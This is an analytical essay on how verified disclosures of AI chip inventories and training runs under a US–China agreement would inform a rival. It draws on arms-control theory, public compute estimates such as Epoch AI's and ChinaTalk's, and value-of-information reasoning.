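# What a rival state learns from verified data on AI compute and training runs

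## AI compute, training runs and the risk in disclosing them

Compute means either the calculation that AI chips do, counted in operations, or the chip capacity available to do it. Developers of advanced AI also need data and skilled researchers, but compute is by far the easiest of these for an outsider to measure. A large stock of AI chips fills warehouse-sized buildings, draws about as much power as a town and comes from a handful of manufacturers, whereas people carry ideas in their heads and can copy files in seconds. Proposals for international agreements on AI therefore tend to start with compute. Two rival states that wanted some assurance about each other's AI development could each disclose how many chips they hold and what large computations they run on them.

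A state that discloses figures on its AI compute and training runs to prove compliance may also show a rival something about its strength, plans or weak points. States have refused arms control agreements for this reason before. How much a rival would learn depends on what the figures measure.

The basic unit of AI compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Engineers measure the size of a training run, one continuous computation that produces or improves an AI model, by its total FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip released in 2022, can do roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number format commonly used for training. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so a developer might get 40% of that speed in practice. At that rate, 10,000 H100s running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

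States and firms own many different chips, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing speed. A chip half as fast as an H100 counts as half of one. The conversion leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a good deal when thousands of chips work on one model. A country's compute stock is the total AI chip capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, that the state and the firms under its jurisdiction hold at a given time.

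Most of that capacity goes to pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. In pretraining, a program feeds a new model an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts the next piece of text better. This can take months on a large cluster, and it gives the model its general knowledge. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Inference is the use of a trained model, for instance to answer a customer's question or carry out a job. One answer takes very little compute, but a popular service produces them in huge numbers. The categories overlap because a model in reinforcement learning uses inference to generate the attempts that are graded. Anyone who drafts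 a rule about "training runs" has to decide whether to count that work as training or inference.

### What the parties would hand over

A monitoring agreement could include chip inventories, which list the number, type and location of the AI chips a state and its firms hold. It could also include declarations of the size, location and dates of large training runs. If the parties report at regular intervals, each side also sees how fast the other is adding chips and whether its training runs are becoming larger or more frequent.

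In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, imagines a specific agreement of this kind between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on the chips the deal covers. A run above that threshold would be forbidden unless the developer declared it and accepted monitoring. National law in both countries would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records, in which any later alteration shows. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive a narrow set of those records, compare them with chip inventories and other evidence, and ask for access to a site when something looked wrong. The parties would agree beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

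A declaration is of little use to a monitor who does not know what chips exist. The inventories give the secretariat the size of each cluster, which limits how many FLOP it can perform in a month, so the secretariat can check whether the declared runs and other reported uses fit within that total.

This agreement lets either side train as large a model as it likes, provided it warns the other. Daley thinks such a bargain is plausible only if both sides expect AI development to continue, neither believes that a small temporary lead will become a monopoly, and a state would lose more from an emergency scramble to catch up with a surprise than it would gain from secrecy. A state that expects a large lead to become permanent would have little reason to sign, because warning its rival would give away part of that lead. Daley assumes, without arguing for it, that the two governments share enough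 interest to bargain. The two-country form is also a simplification, since chips in third countries can train models for either party.

### Why monitoring can sink an agreement

Arming is expensive, and in principle two states could negotiate whatever outcome their arms race would have produced and save the money, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse inspections because inspectors see more than what they came to check. A visit that confirms that a military base has no banned weapons also shows how one might attack the base. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation for the rarity of arms control, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state can prove it is not cheating by letting the other side inspect.

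The model has two states, A and B. B can arm, and A can respond to B's arming, or to the prospect of it, with a costly action such as an attack, sanctions or a build-up of its own. In each period, A either takes that action or offers B a share of whatever they are disputing. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to invest in arms. An investment costs B *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, A still detects the attempt with probability *τ*, which depends on A's satellites, spies and intercepts when B stays closed and rises when B opens up.

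Without a deal, B stays closed and arms if it can, and A either puts up with this or pays to counter it. A deal saves both of them those costs. Call the saving *S*. A can use it to reward B for complying and can withdraw the reward on catching B cheating. B will comply if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where *δ* is the weight the parties give to the next period relative to this one, and *G* is how much better off B would be newly armed than caught and punished. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, less its cost. The left side is the reward B stands to lose, weighted by the chance that its cheating comes to light, either because it succeeds and the new arms become known or because it fails and A detects the attempt. The inequality sets a minimum value of *τ*, and Coe and Vaynman call the need to reach it the transparency requirement. The faster B can arm and the more B would gain,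 the higher the minimum. If A's own intelligence already reaches it, the two can make a deal with no inspections at all.

If A's intelligence falls short, B has to open up, but that openness may improve A's prospects in a conflict. The second condition is therefore that a deal must give A at least as much as it could get by exploiting what it has learned, and B at least as much as it could get by expelling the monitors and arming in the open. If those two amounts add up to more than there is to divide, no terms will keep both parties in the deal. This security requirement limits how much B can safely reveal.

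An example with invented numbers shows how the two limits can be incompatible. Everything in dispute is worth 1 per period and *δ* is 0.9, so the whole stake is worth 10 over time. An attempt to arm reduces B's payoff by 0.2 and has a one-in-five chance of succeeding. Conflict today would leave A with 6 and B with 2 and destroy the remaining 2, while a newly armed B could expect 8. Under these values, A would rather act immediately than let B arm, so a deal could save the 2 that conflict would destroy. The first inequality then requires A to have at least a 36% chance per period of detecting an attempt, and the security condition allows A's expected value from conflict to rise from 6 to at most about 7.

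Suppose A's own intelligence detects only 20% of attempts. The deal works if inspections would detect half of them while raising A's prospects in a conflict to 6.5. But suppose that access sufficient to detect just 30% of attempts already raises A's prospects above 7. Less access than that is too weak to assure A, while that much or more reveals so much that A would do better to use what it has learned than to keep the deal. No level of monitoring then satisfies both states, although both would be better off with an agreement than without one.

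The result depends on how steeply A's military advantage rises with access. Coe and Vaynman prove that if access gave A no advantage, a deal would always be possible, however strongly B was tempted to cheat. This holds because under perfect monitoring A learns that B is arming as soon as it starts, and can respond at least as well as it could have without a deal. A compute agreement therefore fails if the access needed to verify it would itself shift the balance of power too far, not merely because AI might matter enormously to that balance.

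The model assumes that arming is all or nothing, that monitoring is free, and that only one side can arm. Coe and Vaynman report similar results when both sides arm and monitor. That is the relevant case for the United States and China, because each would be both A and B.

Their historical evidence comes from three settings. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections for fear of exposing its military weaknesses, while France wanted them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. The powers did limit large warships, which each could count by ordinary espionage. In the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered arms that each superpower could monitor from outside. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles and did involve inspections, became possible when the two sides came to see the tradeoff as mild. The third setting is Iraq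 after the 1991 Gulf War, when it obstructed weapons inspectors. The arms races in these settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not estimate how much of the arming the tradeoff caused. They picked the cases for their variety and found a severe tradeoff in each.

The minimum level of transparency also depends less on technical questions than the algebra suggests. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each government had based its number on how much doubt it could tolerate, not on seismology. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. A compute agreement would raise the same sort of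 dispute over how large a hidden training run monitors must be able to detect, and how soon.

### Where AI data centers fall

Coe and Vaynman expect the tradeoff to be worse for some technologies than for others, and they compare two ways of restraining a nuclear program. A ban on producing fissile material, the fuel of a bomb, requires inspecting reactors and enrichment plants, which are large, few and slow. A ban on turning existing fissile material into weapons might require inspecting many military bases for a small activity that is easily mistaken for conventional explosives testing. To be equally confident of catching a violation, inspectors enforcing the second ban would have to see far more, most of it unrelated to the ban.

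In later work, Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe attributed such differences to two variables. One is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. The other is integration, or how deeply the technology is embedded in the ordinary economy. Both fit fairly directly into the model. If the two uses are hard to tell apart, a violation is less likely to be detected from outside, so the monitor needs to go in. A monitor who inspects a deeply integrated technology sees many things unrelated to the agreement, some of them valuable.

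As Daley notes, ballistic missiles in silos do well on both counts because a silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian equivalent. Biotechnology does badly on both because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may hold commercial processes that its owner has good reason to protect. Partly for such reasons, the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of international verification, though disputes over export controls and biodefense also hurt the negotiations.

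Daley places AI compute uneasily between these two. Its distinguishability depends on whether the observer is outside or inside the data center. A large AI data center is conspicuous from outside because of its power supply and cooling plant, and its chips come through a narrow supply chain. Inside, the same racks may train a commercial chatbot at one time and process military intelligence at another, and an observer can't tell which from the hardware. A count of large sites is therefore close to what states have verified without inspections, but the size and purpose of a single training run are much harder to establish that way.

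AI data centers are near the biotechnology end of the integration scale, since one cluster can serve ordinary customers, scientific research, intelligence analysis and weapons programs. A monitor checking that a declared run stayed within its stated size might want to see how the operator connects its chips, how busy they are and what traffic passes between them. Daley warns that the monitor could also learn a good deal that no one meant to report. Cryptographic methods might make it possible to verify how hardware has been used without exposing the training process. In the model, this would make A's advantage rise less steeply. Daley regards it as conjecture that these methods would hold up against a determined state.

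The danger of inspections depends on more than deep integration. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections endanger a state less when civilian firms own the sites, when those firms play no part in security and when a free press has already reported much of what there is to know. Inspections endanger a state more when its military runs the sites and its government conceals the state of the economy or of its own forces. On that reasoning, the risk depends mainly on what other secrets a site holds. A purely commercial data center might reveal trade secrets but little of use in a war, whereas one that also hosts military work might reveal more. The United States already discloses a lot through company filings and the press, so even under a symmetrical agreement, a given inspection would probably harm it less than it would harm China, at least where the site does no classified work.

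The amount of monitoring needed also depends on the type of agreement. Coe and Vaynman point out that a state limited to a hundred nuclear weapons needs less watching than one limited to zero, because the first few illegal weapons make less difference. Similarly, Daley's agreement keeps large runs legal, so a cheat gains only surprise and has less temptation than under a ban on large runs. The monitor can then accept a lower chance of detection, and so needs less access. How much less depends on how useful surprise is, which is hard to estimate while the effects of the next generation of AI are in dispute.

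### Where US–China diplomacy stands

Washington and Beijing have begun to talk about AI risks, but they have announced nothing that resembles Daley's agreement. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, 2026 and proposed a system to alert each other to AI incidents. The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the exchange on AI in that round of trade talks as the first dialogue of its kind.

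Later that week Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments announced a standing dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which match closely and give the same purpose for the dialogue, to "exchange views on risks and benefits." The White House text uses "super intelligence," President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI." Neither passage mentions chips, training runs or verification. The next exchange was due in November.

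Before Trump traveled to Shenzhen in November, Bessent described a dialogue in which the two countries would share methods of testing AI systems and set up a direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met there on November 19, Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent announced the most definite result the next day, saying the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). More than a week later, neither government had explained how this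 would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but BigGo is an aggregator, and its report is weak evidence for anything beyond what Bessent and Xinhua described.

As of early December, neither government appears to have published an account of a separate November round of the dialogue, and no reported result from Shenzhen concerns compute monitoring. Ideas for the next step also focus on other subjects. Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

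Export controls make chips an even harder subject to raise. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities rent computing power. In the CNBC interview that AsiaOne reported, Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. A verified inventory of China's chips would let Washington check that estimate and see how well its restrictions are working, so Beijing has a reason to withhold one even if it isn't cheating.

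## What public sources already reveal, and what a verified figure would add

If Beijing declared its compute stock tomorrow, officials in Washington would compare the figure with their existing estimates and learn only the difference. The marginal information in a figure is how much it changes a rival's estimate, including both the best guess and the range of uncertainty around it. A disclosure can therefore barely change the best guess and still remove most of the uncertainty.

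### When a figure is worth having

A rival may learn a good deal from a figure and have no use for it. In decision theory, information has value only if it could change an action. Take a rival that must choose an action *a*, with a payoff *u*(*a*, *x*) that depends on the other side's true stock *x*. If it chooses now, it takes the action with the highest expected payoff under its current estimate. If it sees a disclosure *d* first, it can choose whatever suits *d*. The value of the information is what the rival gains, on average, by seeing *d* before it chooses:

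V = E_d[ max_a E(u(a, x) | d) ] − max_a E(u(a, x))

E is a probability-weighted average, and E_d averages over every disclosure the rival thinks it might receive. For someone who decides alone, V is never negative, because they can always ignore *d*. V is zero when the same action would be best whatever the disclosure.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival estimates a stock at 2 million H100-equivalents and is 90% sure that it is between 1 and 4 million. The rival is considering a crash program of data center construction, which would gain it 10 if the stock is above 2 million and lose it 10 if the stock is below. Doing nothing yields 0. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected payoff of going ahead is also 0. If the rival could learn the size of the stock first, it would go ahead only if the stock was above 2 million. That would raise its expected payoff to 5, so V is 5.

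A more drastic plan might have the same payoffs but make sense only if the stock exceeds 5 million. If the rival's uncertainty is lognormal, which suits quantities known only to within a multiple, the chance of a stock that large is about 1.5%. The rival would not adopt the plan on its current estimate, and learning the size of the stock first would be worth only 0.15.

The verified figure turns out to be 2.2 million, which raises the rival's best guess by a tenth and narrows the range to almost nothing. This settles the plan that depends on whether the stock exceeds 2 million, where the odds had been about even. It barely affects the plan that depends on whether the stock exceeds 5 million, which the rival was going to reject anyway. Even if the inspectors had missed a tenth of the chips, the true stock would be about 2.4 million, and both answers would stand. A state that worries about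 disclosure should therefore look for plans that depend on a threshold inside its rival's present range. Public sources give a first idea of how wide that range is for the United States and China.

### How outsiders count chips

Most of the public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group in San Francisco, or use its data. Epoch estimates how many chips firms have sold, then who owns them, then who uses them, and the estimates become less certain at each step.

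Chip makers do not consistently publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the totals. Where it can, it gives ranges that it thinks have a 90% chance of containing the true value. For Nvidia and AMD, it starts from the revenue the companies report to investors and divides it among their chip models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world total had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Many of those chips were still in crates or unfinished data centers. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

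Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to owners using vendors' statements, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. It estimates that Google holds about a quarter of the world total. But it tracks only ownership, so it does not show how many chips OpenAI and Anthropic use. They are two of the largest users of AI chips, and they rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies.

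Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tries to fill this gap for five American developers. Its evidence is strongest for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centers drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets out the assumptions needed to convert gigawatts into chips. Epoch AI puts 90% odds on the 1.9 gigawatts being only the power that reaches the computing equipment. If the figure also includes cooling and other losses, the power that reaches the equipment is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. Epoch AI also assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling 1.5 to six months earlier. The delay matters because newer chips do more work per watt. Dividing the power by the watts each type of chip needs gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90%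 range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

Spending provides a check on the estimate from power use. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at plausible rental prices would pay for about 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives about 506,000 and the power method 384,000.

The figures for other developers rest on weaker evidence. Anthropic's comes mainly from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on computing that year. Epoch AI offers several explanations, such as cheaper chips or growth late in the year, and widens the range to between 842,000 and 1.7 million. Google DeepMind's range is 1.0 to 2.5 million because outsiders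 can't see how Google divides its chips among its AI lab, its cloud customers and its other products. Outsiders therefore mostly have to guess how even a well-documented American company allocates its compute. Epoch AI also estimates the compute used in individual training runs, which introduces different kinds of error.

### Counting chips at Horinger from orbit

Chinese firms publish less, so analysts start from the buildings. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) gives Epoch AI's estimate for a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, probably among the largest AI sites in China.

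Commercial high-resolution satellite images show the cooling equipment at a data center campus. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units on a roof limit how much power the computers underneath can use. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Those in the north zone have few or no visible cooling towers, so they are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips, which draw more than ten times as much power as ordinary servers in the same space. Four finished buildings in the other zones have dense cooling, enough for about 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

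The images also gave clues about which buildings were running. One showed water vapor over a cooling tower. Others showed colored ghosts of fan blades, which appear when a fan turns while the satellite records one color after another. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks these signs for each building, along with parked cars, construction cranes and a local government notice that the fourth building had passed its completion filing in September. Three buildings were operating by August. Epoch AI assumes that their racks are about 76% full, the rate reported for the surrounding district, and estimates that 170 megawatts are in use.

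Satellite images can't show which chips are in the racks, so Cottier and Bye infer them from estimates of what Huawei was selling four months before each building opened. They estimate that Horinger has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100 by Huawei's published figures, and 8,000 of the older 910B. The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

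The top of that range is almost four times the bottom. Even so, Horinger would have only about 3% of Colossus 2's capacity at the low end and about 12% at the high end, so a rival can already tell that the site can't match the American leader. An inventory would add much more for a rival that wants to know how many chips Huawei's factories actually produce, or how well those chips perform, because the chip count and the performance figure are the weakest steps in the estimate.

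### Estimates of China's total

Horinger is only one site, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (spring 2026) estimates compute for the whole country by adding up four sources of supply. China had legally imported about 460,000 H100-equivalents, produced about 904,000 at home, smuggled in about 452,000 and could use about 1.03 million by renting chips abroad. The total is 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A colleague who worked backwards from the compute that China's models require reached nearly the same number. ChinaTalk takes this as a sign that the estimates are roughly right, though two methods with errors this wide can easily agree by chance.

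In October 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published a higher and more recent figure for China: 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about 1 million of them rented abroad (Avdeev 2026, *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, citing the South China Morning Post). According to the same report, the United States has roughly a 16-fold advantage in compute for training AI, but the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. The think tank attributes part of China's success in closing the gap to distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one.

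Other published ratios are smaller. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the US share of the total performance of AI supercomputers in its database at about 75% and China's at 15%, a ratio of five to one. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites an estimate by the think tank RAND that the American lead in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold. These analysts measured different things at different times. The 16-fold figure covers only training, while the fivefold figure covers large machines regardless of location or use. Verified totals from both governments would settle the ratio of total compute, but the ratio of training compute would remain uncertain unless both sides also declared how they use their chips.

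### Gaps in the public record

Smuggled chips are the part of China's stock that outsiders measure worst. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates their number in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which describe diverted or missing chips totaling nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI scales this up for undetected cases, with a central guess that a quarter of the traffic is detected. The second uses reporting on China's gray market to estimate a total from the number of sellers and the volume each one handles. Combining the two yields 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Much of that spread comes from the detection rate, which Epoch AI allows to be anywhere from 10% to 80% and has no good way to narrow. ChinaTalk's simulation is just as sensitive, and its estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 on news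 that executives at the server maker Supermicro were accused of plotting to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

Capacity rented abroad is even harder to estimate, because a Chinese developer can send its work to a data center in Malaysia without any chip crossing China's border. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only narrow the amount to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. Customs and revenue records help little. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database that uses customs data to estimate where chips are, but a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Caijing (2026), in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, notes that Nvidia bills about 22% of its revenue to Singapore, but more than 99% of the equipment billed there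 goes elsewhere.

Chinese developers can probably use this capacity for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data over such distances. The chips in a training run constantly exchange data with each other, and they can do so quickly if they are all in one building, however far away the developer is. People in the data center business told Caijing that many Chinese firms now train abroad and serve their users at home. If so, an inventory of the chips in China could miss much of the compute behind the country's most advanced models. A compute agreement would have to specify who declares a chip that an American company owns, a Malaysian data center houses and a Chinese laboratory rents.

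Public estimates barely cover military and intelligence computing. Chips that a defense ministry buys from a commercial maker add to that maker's sales, so the world total probably includes them, but the maker's revenue figures do not link them to the ministry. The total would omit chips that a state makes for itself. Epoch AI estimates that the five American developers it tracks used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Smaller developers, advertising systems, robotics, biology and armed forces use some of the rest, but nobody has publicly measured the military share. A verified national total would not reveal that share either. A rival could try to subtract civilian use from the total, but the error in the estimate for OpenAI alone is several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, enough to hide a substantial military cluster.

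These methods also don't measure how heavily the chips are used. H100-equivalents measure how many operations a chip could do in theory. A spinning fan shows that a building is operating, but a half-idle data hall can look much like a full one. ChinaTalk does not subtract burned-out chips from its estimate, and Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled chips. A company's behavior occasionally offers a clue. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes reports from November that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had capped free users' daily use and cut off long conversations to save scarce computing power. Such reports suggest that one firm is short of chips, but they are little help in estimating a whole country's computing power.

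H100-equivalents leave out memory, so they can also understate how useful a chip is. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the contemporary H200 but high memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data. By Epoch AI's count, China bought about 1.5 million H20s, or only about 224,000 H100-equivalents. Yet ChinaTalk argues that an H20 may beat an H100 at running models for users. A rival would therefore learn more from an inventory that lists chips by model than from a single total, particularly about how much AI the other side can run as opposed to train.

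### Would disclosure be symmetrical?

Identical declarations would add different amounts of information, because the existing estimates differ so much in quality. The table shows how wide the main public ranges are. The last column divides the top of each 90% range by the bottom.

| Quantity | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Top ÷ bottom | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI, compute used | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 | Epoch AI |
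| OpenAI, compute used | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.7 | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, compute used | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.0 | Epoch AI |
| Google DeepMind, compute used | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 | Epoch AI |
| China, all sources | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 2.7 | ChinaTalk |
| China, rented abroad | 1.03 million | 0.6–1.8 million | 3.0 | ChinaTalk |
| Horinger | 81,000 | 36,000–141,000 | 3.9 | Cottier and Bye |
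| China, smuggled chips | 660,000 | 0.29–1.6 million | 5.5 | Epoch AI |

China's national total has a wider range than the figure for any American developer in the table. The comparison is rough, because the American rows describe companies and the Chinese ones mostly describe a country. Still, one would expect a national total to have the narrower range, because errors in its separate parts tend to cancel when they are added up.

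Chinese developers often disclose less than American ones, even about which chips they use. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the documents published with the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform and found that, among notable laboratories, only Zhipu AI had stated that it trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. Journalists have widely reported that DeepSeek does too, but DeepSeek has not said so in its model documentation. Some of what the public knows about DeepSeek's computing comes from a leaked transcript, which spread online after its founder, Liang Wenfeng, spent about four hours privately answering investors' questions, as Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* recounts. DeepSeek reportedly paused its fundraising after the leak.

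China's government publishes a national compute total. Tao reports an official figure of 788 exaFLOP per second for June 2025. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ FLOP, and an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so this is nearly 800,000 H100-equivalents. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a speech in which a Chinese official gave 1,590 exaFLOP per second for the end of 2025, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the official used the same number format. That is close to ChinaTalk's own estimate of about 1.8 million for chips inside China, excluding rented capacity. But a reader's comment is thin evidence, and it is unclear from this one which machines the official counted. Beijing may therefore have less to hide about its total than its secrecy about individual sites suggests, though outsiders have no particular reason to believe the number.

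A breakdown would harm China more. If it declared every American chip on its territory, Washington could subtract the legal imports, which ChinaTalk puts between 395,000 and 570,000 H100-equivalents, and the remainder would be smuggled chips. The uncertainty about smuggling would shrink from 1.3 million to under 200,000, which would help Washington decide how much to spend on enforcement. 정 (2026) reports in *"中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* that Washington plans to raise the number of its export control officers abroad from 8 in 2025 to 20 by the end of 2026, and to 65 a year after that if Congress funds them. An American inventory would give Beijing nothing comparable to act on, since American firms buy their chips legally.

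If site-by-site declarations had to include classified clusters, the United States might, in at least this respect, reveal more non-public information than China would. The American stock of AI compute is far larger, and the public knows as little about the share that serves the military or the intelligence agencies as it does about China's.

### What governments know beyond the public record

The formula for V uses a government's secret estimate, which should be at least as good as the public one. Intelligence agencies can read everything Epoch AI reads. They also have their own satellites, intercepts and informants, and a government can demand records from firms under its jurisdiction. Public ranges are therefore best read as an upper limit on how much a verified figure would teach a rival state.

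How far below that limit the truth lies is mostly a matter of inference, but the American government has disclosed some of its information. Caijing reports that on July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, publicly said that the Chinese developer Moonshot had trained its model on a cluster of Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. That level of detail suggests a better source than satellite pictures, though it could have come from a company's records as easily as from espionage. By August 7, the Commerce Department's export control bureau had reportedly opened an inquiry into how Chinese firms obtain Nvidia chips and computing power through third parties abroad, which suggests that the government did not already have a complete picture of that trade.

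The people who make the public estimates do not seem confident that Washington has a good estimate of its own. ChinaTalk hopes that the government secretly keeps a credible figure, and argues for rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says that, as far as its author knows, providers do not share rental figures with the US government. This suggests that American agencies know a fair amount about particular clusters but rather less about the total.

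Under the Commerce Department rule of November 2026, an overseas data center needs a license to rent a Chinese company more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Existing suppliers have until February 2027 to get one or stop. License applications should give Washington a record of customers and quantities that it apparently lacked. This would reduce how much new information a Chinese declaration reveals, which weakens one of Beijing's reasons to refuse to make one. The record would not include rentals that move to unlicensed suppliers.

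Much less is public about what Chinese intelligence knows of American computing. Because American firms publish so much, it probably needs secret sources mainly for classified systems and for how companies divide their compute. Beijing may also lack complete information about China's own stock of chips. Gray-market sellers in China handle from a few dozen chips to thousands, and buyers have good reason to keep quiet in case Washington finds their suppliers. The Chinese government might therefore be the first to learn something from a national inventory.

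### What verification adds to an accurate estimate

Verification can still be useful to an agency whose best guess is already good. Suppose that in the invented example the agency's best guess before the disclosure was already 2.2 million, and it was 90% sure that the stock lay between 1.8 and 2.7 million. It would have to allow a 22% chance that the true figure was below 2 million, and the construction program would have an expected payoff of about 5.6. If the agency could learn the stock for certain, the rival would skip the program in the cases where it loses money, and the expected payoff would rise to about 7.8. The gain of 2.2 from certainty alone is nearly half of what the figure was worth to a rival with the much vaguer estimate.

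Officials may also act on a verified figure when they would not act on a secret estimate. An agency that reveals its estimate risks revealing its methods, so it may be unable to show its evidence to allies, to the legislature or to the state it suspects. Both parties to an agreement can cite a figure that inspectors have checked, and can use it as a common baseline for judging whether an undeclared cluster found later breaks the agreement.

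The formula for V describes a single party deciding alone, so it leaves out what changes when two governments receive a verified figure together. Each then knows the figure and knows that the other does too. Economists and game theorists call a fact common knowledge when each side also knows that the other knows that it knows, and so on without end. Suppose China holds 2.2 million H100-equivalents and American intelligence has estimated exactly that, but Beijing cannot see the estimate. If Beijing fears that Washington believes the number is 4 million, it may expect an American crash program and start one of its own. If it thinks Washington believes the number is 1 million, it may feel the need to display strength. Washington would learn nothing new about the stock from a verified declaration, but the declaration would remove both of Beijing's worries.

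Shared knowledge also has drawbacks. A weaker state sometimes gains from a rival's doubt, because a rival that can't rule out 4 million has to plan for it. A verified figure of 2.2 million ends that advantage, and the state can't easily regain it. An openly acknowledged figure also leaves a government less free to ignore a problem. Officials in Washington who privately believed that China had a million smuggled H100-equivalents could choose not to raise the matter during trade talks. That would be much harder once both governments had confirmed the number and Congress had heard it.

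## What a compute total says about the AI a state can build and run

A government that obtains a rival's chip inventory has little interest in chips for their own sake. It wants to know how strong the rival's AI could become and how much of it the rival could run. The capability ceiling of a compute stock is the strongest AI, or the largest use of AI, that the stock would allow. The step from a chip count to a ceiling looks short, and people often take it without noticing, for instance when they treat a tenfold lead in chips as a comparable lead in AI. It needs four premises:

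1. How capable a model is depends on how much compute goes into training it.
2. A state can't put more compute into a training run than its own stock supplies.
3. The rival knows the state's algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability its developers get from a given amount of compute.
4. The state's chips can all work together on one run.

A rival that knows a state's stock of AI chips can estimate the best model the state could train, but the estimate can be wrong in either direction. If the chips can't work together, the estimate is too high, and the rival will only be too cautious. But if the state trains more efficiently than the rival believes, or gets capability from somewhere other than its own training runs, its AI can be better than the rival estimated.

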